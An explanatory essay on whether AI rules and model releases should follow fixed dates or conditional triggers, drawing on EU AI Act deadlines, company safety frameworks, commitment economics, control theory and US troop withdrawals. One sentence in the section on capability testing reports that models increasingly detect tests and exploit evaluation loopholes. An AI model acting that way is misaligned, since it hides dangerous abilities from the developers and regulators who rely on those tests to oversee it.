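# Fixed Timetables and Conditional Triggers for AI Deployment and Regulation

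## What are fixed timetables and conditional triggers?

Governments and companies can schedule a step with artificial intelligence (AI), such as bringing a law into force, releasing a model or ending a pause, by setting a date (a fixed timetable) or a condition that must be met first (a conditional trigger). The European Union set dates for its rules on high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products from 2 August 2028, whatever AI systems can do by then. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, sets conditions in its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*. The company defines measurable thresholds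 of dangerous ability and promises not to deploy models that reach them until it has built sufficient safeguards. The promise has no date, and a model might reach a threshold next month or never.

A fixed timetable is a schedule, announced in advance, on which a step happens on a stated date whatever the circumstances. A conditional trigger is a rule that a step happens, or a review begins, when a stated condition is met. Either can permit something, such as a release, or restrict something, such as further training. OpenAI's promise is an if-then commitment, a common type of conditional trigger: if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, either stated safeguards will be in place or work will be delayed.

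### How developers build, test and release AI models

The conditions that people attach to AI mostly concern making and using general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text, images or audio through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they refine the result, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They then combine the model with other components to make a usable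 system, such as ChatGPT, which contains the model GPT-5.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adopts an official definition of frontier systems as those that match or exceed "the most advanced models", and notes that an earlier version used the phrase "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the boundary moves as models improve, so a system that counts as frontier this year can drop out of the category next year without changing.

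Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as posing systemic risk and places stricter requirements on their providers. The raw count doesn't account for better algorithms, which produce the same ability with fewer operations, so analysts also use effective compute, which adjusts for them. If a developer triples its training compute in a year while its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a doubled rate of progress in its risk policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as two years' worth of growth in one year. Because growth multiplies from year to year, that would be 9 × 9 = 81 times in this example, not 18.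 Neither measure captures everything that makes a model more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the moment of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

In a capability test, developers give a model tasks that stand in for a dangerous use, such as answering questions that a novice would need answered to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help such novices. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability can therefore go unnoticed before release.

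A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Companies set out these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test for severe risks and respond to them. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most of these practices are still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

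The effect of a threshold also depends on which activity it governs. Scaling means training more capable models, usually with more compute. Internal use means that the developer's own staff use a model for practical work, and public release makes it available to people and organisations outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. A rule that applies only at public release lets a company use a powerful model internally indefinitely, while outsiders know little about it. A company can release a model by selling access to it while keeping the weights, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

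### The parts of a trigger

A usable conditional trigger specifies an indicator, a threshold, who measures, who decides, what follows, and what happens if nobody can tell whether the condition holds. "We will pause if the model becomes dangerous" has the form of a conditional trigger, but nobody could apply it as it stands because it leaves most of these unspecified.

The indicator is the quantity or event that someone observes. Koessler and colleagues compare three candidates for AI. Training compute is easy to measure and to forecast before training starts, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities are a better proxy but harder to assess. Regulators ultimately care about risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable.

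Other people must also be able to check an indicator. Late in 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits on advanced AI based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news item that relays reporting by TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and third parties cannot verify them.

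The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the trigger fires. Older industries often set it as a number. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 broadly acceptable.

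Capability thresholds for AI are mostly defined in words rather than numbers. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. The second test includes a number, but someone still has to judge what the rate would have been without automation and why it rose. The company concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

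Measuring and deciding are separate jobs, but the same organisation may do both, as OpenAI and Anthropic normally do for their own models. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses whether safeguards suffice and makes recommendations, and management makes the final decision. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk assessment, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve. Anthropic requires a full outside review when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The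 trust can also ask for one.

A conditional trigger can require a review or an action. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain kinds of risk well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. This promise does not require the company to stop using the model. OpenAI's thresholds go further by requiring safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical as abilities that could open unprecedented new ones. The Critical trigger has fired once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records the company's decision on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and so required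 stronger safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues would attach stronger consequences to better indicators. They would use training compute only as an initial filter, to identify models that deserve scrutiny and precautionary measures. They would use capability thresholds to determine when a company must add safeguards before going ahead with a high-stakes activity. They would use risk estimates to help set those thresholds, but would not base such decisions on the estimates alone until they improve.

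The last part is the default, which is what happens if the evidence does not settle whether the condition holds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an unusually exact default. When automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the responsible teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

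Doubt has nearly the opposite effect in one of Anthropic's commitments. The company will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Without clear evidence, the commitment does not apply, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgement. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Because capability tests are often inconclusive, the rule for what happens when evidence is unclear may decide more cases than the threshold does.

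### What lies behind a date

Anyone who sets a fixed date for a rule is forecasting that the world will be ready by then. The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of its high-risk rules. Companies needed technical standards to show them how to comply, and member states needed authorities to supervise them, but both the standards and the authorities were late. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the date would endanger the effective application of the rules and raise costs without justification. A conditional trigger would have replaced the unwritten assumption of readiness with an indicator in the rule that somebody had to check.

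The other hidden part is the power to postpone. Under an urgent procedure, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication and six days before the original deadline. So "whatever the circumstances" holds only as long as those who can change the date choose not to, and it matters who they are. Changing a date in EU law requires the agreement of Parliament and Council, while a company can change its own release date by itself.

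An escape clause releases a party from a commitment in circumstances stated beforehand, and is narrower than a general power to postpone. Timetables and triggers can both include escape clauses. Anthropic's promise to delay development, for example, lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### Mixed forms

Many rules combine a date with a condition, or set a deadline for a decision without specifying the outcome. Five forms of these rules are common.

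- Condition with a long-stop date. The step happens when the condition holds, and on the long-stop date at the latest even if it does not. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the high-risk rules after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final date in case that confirmation never came.
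- Condition with an earliest date. The step cannot happen before the date even if the condition already holds. High-risk systems on the EU market before the new start dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly from then on.
- Periodic review. An examination takes place at set intervals and may or may not change the policy. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.
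- Expiry unless renewed. A rule or power ends on a date unless someone acts to continue it. Certain bodies that check products under older EU laws may also assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and after that they need a designation under the AI Act.
- Time-limited pause. An activity stops for a stated period. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

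These forms can be combined. The EU rule for systems already on the market has both an earliest date and a condition. For systems intended for public authorities, it also sets a final deadline. Providers and deployers of those systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

Small differences in wording can reverse the effect of inaction. The AI Act gives the Commission certain powers to supplement or amend the rules for five years at a time. Each term extends automatically unless Parliament or Council objects at least three months before it ends, so inaction prolongs the powers, whereas under an expiry clause it would end them. Pauses can also end either on a fixed date or when a condition is met. When OpenAI announced its two-week halt, it also had its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold with no end date. The restart depended on smaller training runs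 and evaluations giving the company more evidence that the models behaved as intended, with OpenAI itself judging when the evidence was enough.

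## When should a date beat a condition, in theory?

A fixed date and a conditional trigger are both promises, and whoever makes one may later want to break it. Economists have worked out when a binding promise is worth making and how much freedom it should leave the person who makes it. Control engineers have studied a related choice, between correcting a machine at regular intervals and correcting it once it has drifted too far.

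### Why a promise can beat a free choice

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government that always chooses the best policy for the current situation can leave everyone worse off, because people act early on what they expect it to do later. This can happen even when the government knows the effects of its actions and pursues agreed social goals.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would rather have no houses there, but once houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. If people believed that the government would never build levees, they would not build houses. But they know that the government will protect any houses they build, so they build them, and the government then builds the levees. This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that the best plan made today is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it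 out.

In the two-period version of their model, the government chooses policies π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub>, people make decisions x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and S measures how well society does. People choose x<sub>1</sub> with an eye to what they expect π<sub>2</sub> to be. A government that waits until the second period to choose π<sub>2</sub> treats x<sub>1</sub> as settled, and so ignores this quantity:

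(∂x<sub>1</sub>/∂π<sub>2</sub>) × (∂S/∂x<sub>1</sub> + ∂S/∂x<sub>2</sub> × ∂x<sub>2</sub>/∂x<sub>1</sub>)

The first factor is how strongly early decisions respond to later policy. The second is how much those early decisions matter to society, both directly and through later decisions. If either factor is zero, the government loses nothing by waiting to decide. So a promised date is worth more when other people prepare differently because of it. The start date of a regulation usually has this effect, since companies invest and hire to meet it, but a date on which a company plans to look at its own test results may not.

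Kydland and Prescott also applied the argument to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A central bank that can set policy freely therefore has a reason to create surprise inflation. People foresee this and expect more inflation, so inflation rises and unemployment stays where it was. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this was surprising because the problem arises even in a society of identical households, without a greedy ruler or conflicting goals. The harm may be substantial. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, took a standard model of the economy, added a central bank that cannot commit itself, and calculated a large loss of welfare compared with inflation targeting.

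This argument supports binding promises, but it does not favour dates over conditions. Kydland and Prescott note that a policy in their framework can depend on observable events. A central bank that promises low interest rates until unemployment falls to a stated level has committed itself as much as one that promises them until a stated month.

Commitment also comes in degrees. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, modelled a central bank that breaks its promises with a constant probability known to the public. Full commitment and full discretion are the two extremes. Most dates in law lie between them, because a legislature can amend its own laws.

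### How much discretion to leave

A promise that allows no exceptions works badly when something unforeseen happens. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied a way to allow exceptions without making the promise worthless. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker responds too little to shocks to output. The government keeps the power to dismiss the banker at a cost, c. If G(z) is what the government would gain by overriding the banker after a shock of size z, the strict policy stands as long as

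G(z) ≤ c

After an extreme shock, the gain from dismissing the banker would outweigh the loss, so the threat forces the banker to give way. By the same logic, using an escape clause in a timetable should carry a penalty. Without one, people will expect a postponement whenever a deadline becomes inconvenient. If the penalty is too severe, nobody will use the clause in an emergency. A penalty also works when outsiders cannot check the reasons for an exception, because it deters weak excuses without anyone having to judge them.

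Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked how much choice to leave to someone who has private information but also a bias. In their main case, a person decides today how freely she may spend later. By then she will know how urgent her needs are, which nobody else can verify, but she will also be tempted to overspend. The urgency of her needs is θ, which averages 1, and β is her self-restraint, where 1 means no temptation. Today she values later spending c and savings k at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W convert money into satisfaction. When she spends, she will value them at θU(c) + βW(k), which gives savings too little weight.

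Without temptation, she should leave herself every option. If her urgency never varied, she should fix her spending in advance. With both temptation and varying urgency, Amador and colleagues found that the best rule always includes a minimum level of savings, which acts as a cap on spending. For many common distributions of urgency, the cap is the whole rule and she chooses freely below it. It starts to bind at the urgency θ<sub>p</sub> for which

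θ<sub>p</sub>/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θ<sub>p</sub>]

The left side is how urgent her needs seem from her behaviour at θ<sub>p</sub>, where temptation makes them look more urgent than they are. The right side is the average true urgency in all cases at or above θ<sub>p</sub>. Suppose urgency is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8. Then θ<sub>p</sub> is 1, because 1/0.8 and the average of the values from 1 to 1.5 are both 1.25. She chooses freely in the less urgent half of cases and spends the capped amount in the rest. She should have less discretion when her bias is stronger, and none if β falls to 0.5.

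The model concerns money, but a company or agency deciding when to act may also know more than outsiders about whether it is ready and want more time whatever the facts. The equivalent of the spending cap is a deadline, before which the company or agency can act whenever it chooses. Amador and colleagues add that if outsiders could observe and verify the person's urgency, a contract could depend on it directly and there would be no trade-off. By the same reasoning, a rule can rely on a condition alone if outsiders can check it, but also needs a date if only an interested party can.

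The best rule sometimes needs more than a cap. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best rule can include "money burning", in which the person must throw away resources to make certain choices. For timing, this would mean penalizing extra delay as well as limiting it.

### A worked example

Suppose a government wants to start safety inspections of a product as soon as its inspectors are ready, which is equally likely to happen in any of the next 24 months. Each month of starting too early does 3 units of harm, because companies halt work while they wait for inspectors who cannot do the job. Each month of starting too late does 1 unit, because risky products go unchecked.

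If the government must set a date now, it can compare the effects of moving that date a month later. The delay adds a loss of 1 if the inspectors are already ready and avoids a loss of 3 if they are not. It is worthwhile until the chance that they are ready reaches 3/(3 + 1), or three-quarters, which happens at month 18. 
Choosing month 18 gives a 75% chance of starting late, by nine months on average, and a 25% chance of starting early, by three months on average. The expected loss is 0.75 × 9 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 9.

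A conditional trigger with perfect measurement never fires early. If measuring, deciding and giving notice take L months, the start is always L months late and costs L. The government must also pay for monitoring, M, and other people bear a cost, U, because they cannot plan for a known date. The trigger is better when

L + M + U < 9

With a lag of two months, monitoring costs of 1 and planning costs of 2, the trigger costs 5 in total, much less than the date. If companies need six months' notice on top of the two-month lag, L rises to 8. Even if the notice cuts their planning costs to 1, the trigger then costs 10, more than the date.

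A date also works better when the forecast is more precise. If each month too early adds 3 to the loss and each month too late adds 1, the expected loss from the best date is always three-eighths of the width, in months, of the window in which readiness may fall. Narrowing the window from 24 months to 12 would cut the expected loss from 9 to 4.5, which is below the trigger's 5. Even if each month too early added 30 instead of 3, the expected loss with a 24-month window would rise only to 11.6, because the government would choose a date just after month 23. But this assumes that the inspectors will be ready by month 24, and the loss could be much larger if they are not.

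Real measurements contain errors, so a trigger can also fire early. Suppose an instant test is equally likely to indicate readiness four months too early or four months too late. If the government acts on each result immediately, its average loss is 8. Waiting another four months after every result reduces the average loss to 4, because the government never starts early. Safety margins in tests of AI models use the same reasoning.

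### When somebody gains from delay

So far the example has assumed that nobody can influence when the inspectors are ready. But Kydland and Prescott's main point was that economic planning is "a game against rational economic agents". Suppose that the companies facing inspection help to train the inspectors, or supply the evidence that the inspectors are ready, and would rather have no inspections. Under a trigger, each month they stall delays inspections by a month, so the loss has no upper limit if they can stall indefinitely. In the example, the loss is 5 under the trigger and 9 under the date, so the date is better if the companies stall for more than four months on average.

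Under a fixed date, companies gain nothing by stalling the measurement, but they can still slow the training itself. If they delay readiness by six months, the average loss from starting at month 18 rises from 9 to 12.

Companies might also expect the government to postpone the date. Suppose that in the original example the inspectors are not ready at month 18 but will be at some point in the next six months. The expected loss is 9 if the government goes ahead and only 2.25 if it moves the date to month 22.5, so postponing looks clearly better. But if companies can foresee this, they have a reason to make sure the inspectors are late.

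Adding a long-stop date to a trigger limits the damage from stalling, which can then delay inspections only until that date. The table compares this rule with a pure date and a pure trigger. It assumes that there is a two-month lag and that companies can stall the measurement but not the training. It leaves out monitoring and planning costs.

| Rule | Expected cost with honest measurement | Expected cost if companies stall as long as they can |
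|---|---|---|
| Fixed date at month 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Trigger alone | 2 | No limit |
| Trigger with long-stop at month 24 | 1.9 | 12 |
| Trigger with long-stop at month 20 | 2.6 | 9.3 |
| Trigger with long-stop at month 18 | 3.7 | 9 |

A long-stop at month 20 adds only 0.6 to the cost of a trigger if the companies don't stall, and caps the cost at about that of the best fixed date if they do. The best month for the long-stop depends on how likely they are to stall. It is about month 23 if they never stall, about month 20 if there is an even chance that they stall to the end, and month 18, the best fixed date, if they are certain to stall. A long-stop also reduces planning costs, because everyone knows the latest possible start.

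This protection works only against people who want delay. Suppose a company wants to sell a product quickly and also runs the test that decides when it is safe. If it declares the product ready on the first day, the sale comes 12 months too soon on average and costs 36. A long-stop date would not prevent this, but an earliest date of month 18 would hold the cost to 9. A long-stop can even do harm, because it would allow the sale of an unsafe product once the time ran out. A deadline for deciding, with refusal as a possible result, avoids this danger.

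### When to look and when to act

Inspections start once, but many policies need repeated correction. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, studied a quantity that wanders at random. They compared pushing it back to zero at regular intervals with doing so whenever it has drifted a set distance, d.

If the random drift has a variance of one unit per month and the controller corrects it every h months, the average squared error is h/2. If the controller acts only when the drift reaches d, it acts every d² months on average and the average squared error is d²/6. The two controllers act equally often on average when d² equals h, and the error with the threshold is then h/6, a third of the error with the schedule. For example, a controller with a threshold of 2 acts every four months on average and has an average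 squared error of 0.67, compared with 2 for a controller that acts every four months on schedule. The schedule does worse because it sometimes acts when the drift is still small and sometimes acts only after the drift has grown large.

This result favours triggers, but it counts only the actions, not the effort of the constant monitoring it assumes. Åström and Bernhardsson found that checking at intervals works nearly as well as constant monitoring only if the checks are much more frequent than the actions.

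The advantage can also shrink when a single correction must handle several quantities at once. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (2017) puts the periodic error for n independent quantities of this kind at between 1 + 2/n and 3 times the event-based error. With ten quantities, the periodic error is guaranteed to be at least 20% larger, but no more than that is guaranteed.

A fixed schedule can outperform a conditional trigger when there are many separate decision-makers. Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023), in *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, studied agents that drift separately but need to stay close to one another. Each agent monitors only itself, and the first to drift too far triggers a correction for all of them. The researchers proved that beyond a certain number of agents, a fixed schedule keeps the group better aligned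 for the same average rate of correction. In a large group, one agent's large drift is little evidence that the others have drifted far. For the others, corrections simply come at irregular intervals, which are worse than equal ones because errors build up during the long gaps. Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer (2022), in *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus*, found that event-based control can also perform worse than a schedule when agents make heavy use of a shared communication network. An agency that receives many alarms at once could have the same problem.

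All these comparisons assume random disturbances. Engineers also judge a controller by its worst case, the largest error that a disturbance of a given size can cause. *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control and transmit at a smaller average rate* (2023) shows that a trigger cannot beat the best periodic controller on one such measure while also communicating less often. A benefit that depends on random disturbances is therefore less reliable against an opponent who chooses them.

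When looking and acting both cost something, the best rule is a mixture. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2011), in *Optimal Price Setting With Observation and Menu Costs*, studied a firm whose ideal price drifts at random. The firm pays one cost to find out what the ideal price is and another to change its own price. In the 2010 working paper they solve three cases:

- If only looking is costly, the firm looks at equal intervals and changes its price every time, which is a fixed timetable.
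- If only changing the price is costly, the firm watches constantly and acts when the gap between its price and the ideal reaches a threshold, which is a conditional trigger.
- If both are costly, the firm looks at intervals but acts only if the gap exceeds a threshold.

In the mixed case, the firm also uses what it has just seen to decide when to look again. If it leaves the price alone, the time until the next look is approximately

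τ = τ̂ − (gap/σ)²

Here τ̂ is the longest interval and σ measures how fast the ideal price drifts. If τ̂ is 12 months and σ is 1% per month, a firm that finds a gap of 1% checks again in 11 months. If it finds a gap of 3%, still below its threshold, it checks again in three months, because the gap may soon cross the threshold. After changing the price, it waits the full 12 months. The formula assumes no inflation and a small cost of changing prices.

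People may seldom check conditions even when checking is easy. Alvarez and colleagues note that acting may be so burdensome that frequent checks would rarely change what people do.

The inspection example shows how much the interval between reviews matters. Suppose each review of the inspectors' readiness costs half a unit, and the rule starts at the first review that finds them ready. On average, monthly reviews detect readiness half a month late and 12.5 reviews are needed, so the total cost is 6.75. Yearly reviews also cost 6.75 in total, almost all of it from delay. Reviews every three months cost only 3.75. If a review can also reveal how close the inspectors are to being ready, the government can lower the total further by leaving longer gaps at first and shorter ones near the end.

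### What the models leave out

The example assumes that readiness will come within 24 months. For a new technology, the latest possible date may be unknown, and the condition may never be met. In that case a trigger would never fire, while under a long-stop date the step would start unready and losses would grow every month. The choice between them can depend heavily on the probability that the condition is never met, which is also the hardest number to estimate.

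In the example, costs rise steadily each month and the government knows them. This does not describe a step that could cause a sudden disaster, or one that nobody can undo. Waiting has extra value before an irreversible step, because new information may arrive while there is still a choice. But sometimes people can learn whether they are ready only by starting on a small scale.

Amador and colleagues also extended their result to several periods, but only for needs that vary independently from one period to the next. Readiness is rarely independent in this way, since an agency far behind this month will probably be behind next month too. Halac and Yared extended the approach to governments that face persistent shocks.

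The example also leaves out rivals. The loss from a month's delay is always 1, but a company that waits while its competitors go ahead may lose far more than one that waits alongside them. Its best date then depends on theirs. Finally, Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal. People who disagree about how much safety is enough will also disagree about whether a condition holds, even when they see the same measurements, but they can still agree on whether a date has passed.

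## What happened when armies withdrew by date or by condition?

Armies leaving a foreign war have often had to choose between a date and a condition, and the enemy could hear whichever they announced. *Withdrawal Deadlines in War*, a comparison of Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concludes that timetables brought the harms policymakers feared and not the benefits they hoped for. Bosnia and the last years in Afghanistan complicate that conclusion. The United States stayed in Bosnia years past its deadline, and the peace held. In Afghanistan it renounced timetables in 2017 and still lost.

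| Withdrawal | What the United States announced | Who knew the date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, from 1969 | A complete withdrawal of ground combat troops, without a public date | The president and his advisers | North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975 |
| Bosnia, from 1995 | A mission of about one year | Everyone | Troops stayed for nine years and mass violence did not return |
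| Iraq, 2008–2011 | Departure by the end of 2011 | Everyone | Violence fell at first, then flared up after the troops had gone |
| Afghanistan, 2009–2014 | A surge of troops that would start to reverse in July 2011, then an end to combat in 2014 | Everyone | The Taliban gained ground and some troops stayed on |
| Afghanistan, 2017–2021 | Conditions instead of dates, then a schedule agreed with the Taliban | Nobody at first, then everyone | The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 |

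### How the dates came about

North Vietnam demanded a public deadline, and President Richard Nixon refused to give one. Until May 1972 his administration insisted in public that American troops would leave only if North Vietnamese troops did too. According to *Withdrawal Deadlines in War*, he and his advisers had privately timed the withdrawal to the 1972 presidential election, so that South Vietnam would not collapse before the vote. In June 1969 the Pentagon had offered him plans lasting 18, 24, 30 or 42 months. He announced the first departures, 25,000 of 545,000 troops, before his administration had chosen a plan. Nixon said that publishing the timetable would weaken his position in the Paris peace talks, and that he wanted to be able to adjust it to what the Vietnamese forces on each side could do.

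Bill Clinton told Americans in 1995 that the Bosnian mission "should and will take about one year". It lasted nine times as long, with little visible harm. The likely reason is that Bosnia had a peace settlement before the rebuilding began, and 19 times as many international troops per person as Afghanistan did at the same stage. This comparison comes from *What We Need to Learn* (2021), a review of the war in Afghanistan by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American government watchdog, based on more than 760 interviews.

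In Iraq, the host government insisted on a withdrawal date. President George W. Bush wanted troops to leave as Iraqi forces became able to replace them, and he opposed what he called an artificial timetable. But Iraq's vice president told American officials in May 2008 that no security agreement could win political support in Iraq without a timeline. The Americans offered 2015, Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki suggested 2010, and the Americans then offered 2011, the year their own military planners expected Iraq to be secure. *Withdrawal Deadlines in War* recounts that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice believed up to 40,000 troops could stay after that. Maliki agreed in principle but preferred to negotiate the details after his re-election in 2010. Both sides had treated the date as something they would later soften, but they failed to agree on legal immunity for American soldiers, so the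 deadline took effect by default and the troops left in December 2011.

Barack Obama announced the Afghan surge in December 2009 and limited it to 18 months. General David Petraeus told SIGAR that the president surprised his commanders with the date two days before the announcement, and that everyone in the room accepted it. Obama reportedly believed that an open-ended surge would divert money needed after the 2008 financial crisis, help the military press for extensions, and make Afghans more dependent on American aid. In November 2010 he also set 2014 as the end of the combat mission. General John Allen, who later commanded the international force, told SIGAR, "We went from an end-state to an end-date." In March 2015 Obama planned to shrink the American presence to an embassy operation by the end of 2016, but he halted the withdrawal that October.

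Donald Trump declared in August 2017 that "conditions on the ground—not arbitrary timetables" would guide American strategy in Afghanistan. In February 2020 his negotiators signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha that combined a schedule for complete American withdrawal with conditions that the Taliban give assurances on counterterrorism and commit to negotiating with the Afghan government. American officials also hoped that the offer would lead the Taliban to reduce violence and break with al-Qaeda.

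Troop withdrawals were easier to verify than the Taliban's ties to al-Qaeda, and the Taliban could hold talks without conceding anything. In practice the United States had to judge for itself whether the Taliban were complying, and the obvious penalty it could impose was to halt its withdrawal. The US defence secretary said that the country would "not hesitate to nullify the agreement". But SIGAR found that the Taliban increased violence after signing and that their ties to al-Qaeda appeared to be deepening, while the Trump administration withdrew troops even faster than the agreement required. The conditions had stopped affecting the schedule well before April 2021, when President Joe Biden announced that all troops would leave by September, whatever the Taliban did.

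### Waiting out the withdrawal

American veterans of Afghanistan attribute the saying "You have the watches, we have the time" to a member of the Taliban. It sums up the main objection to publishing a withdrawal date, which is that an enemy who knows when an army will leave can save its strength until then.

The best quantitative evidence comes from *Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021), which studies the two-step handover from NATO-led forces to Afghan forces. Afghan forces first took responsibility for a district's security while foreign troops stayed nearby to support them. The foreign troops later closed their bases and left. The paper uses military records of more than 200,000 insurgent attacks between 2008 and 2014, and survey answers from about 370,000 Afghans.

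For the first step, they compared districts that had already passed to Afghan forces with districts that had not, before and after each handover. This was possible because districts changed hands in five groups between 2011 and 2014. After a handover, incidents with casualties fell by roughly a tenth, or 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the figures typically vary). Gunfights and other close-range attacks fell by 0.1 standard deviations and bomb explosions by 0.075. Residents also reported that security had improved.

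The second step was harder to study, because commanders may have closed bases first where they expected calm. A simple comparison showed no effect of closures on violence, possibly for that reason. Fetzer and colleagues therefore predicted closures from each base's distance to the ten airports that could take the cargo planes carrying heavy equipment out of the country. Bases far from those airports tended to close first. With this method, they estimated that the departure of foreign troops raised violence by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, which more than cancelled the earlier fall. The estimate assumes that, after 2011, distance from these airports affected violence only through the closures. To support this assumption, the researchers controlled for distance to other airports and to provincial borders.

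They explain the pattern with a model in which insurgents "lie low". The Taliban are either strong or weak compared with the Afghan forces, but NATO can see only how much they attack. Let σ be the chance that they are weak. If NATO stays, it deters later attacks at a cost of cμ, where μ is the size of its force and c is the cost per unit. If it leaves and the Taliban turn out to be strong, it suffers a loss of 1. Strong Taliban can then hide their strength by holding back, and NATO will leave, if

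1 − σ < cμ < 1

The first inequality means that, after a quiet period, the expected loss from leaving is smaller than the loss from staying. The second means that NATO would have stayed if it had known the Taliban were strong. For example, if there is a 70% chance that the Taliban are weak and the loss from staying is 0.5, the expected loss from leaving after a quiet period is 0.3, so NATO leaves. An early attack would reveal that the Taliban were strong and raise the expected loss from leaving to 1, so NATO would stay. Strong Taliban therefore do better by waiting, provided they care more about the period after the withdrawal than the period before it.

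Fetzer and colleagues conclude that a long, announced withdrawal gives insurgents an opportunity to respond strategically. But their model also shows a risk in using conditions. In the model, NATO bases its decision on the level of violence, which gives the Taliban a reason to reduce it. If NATO were certain to leave on a fixed date, the Taliban would have no need to deceive it, though they might still save their strength.

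The real handover mixed both methods. A joint Afghan and NATO board was meant to choose districts by conditions such as local security and the ability of Afghan forces, but the whole process had to finish by the end of 2014. The board's assessments remain classified, and President Hamid Karzai reportedly included some districts that it had not recommended, for ethnic and regional balance. The US Defense Department took the calm as a good sign, reporting in July 2013 that Afghan forces had performed effectively and lost no major bases. Fetzer and colleagues say they cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that the Taliban held back just to speed up the departure, regardless of what NATO believed about their strength.

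Their study also cannot isolate the effect of announcing 2014 as the end date, because it compares districts with one another and all of them faced the same national deadline.

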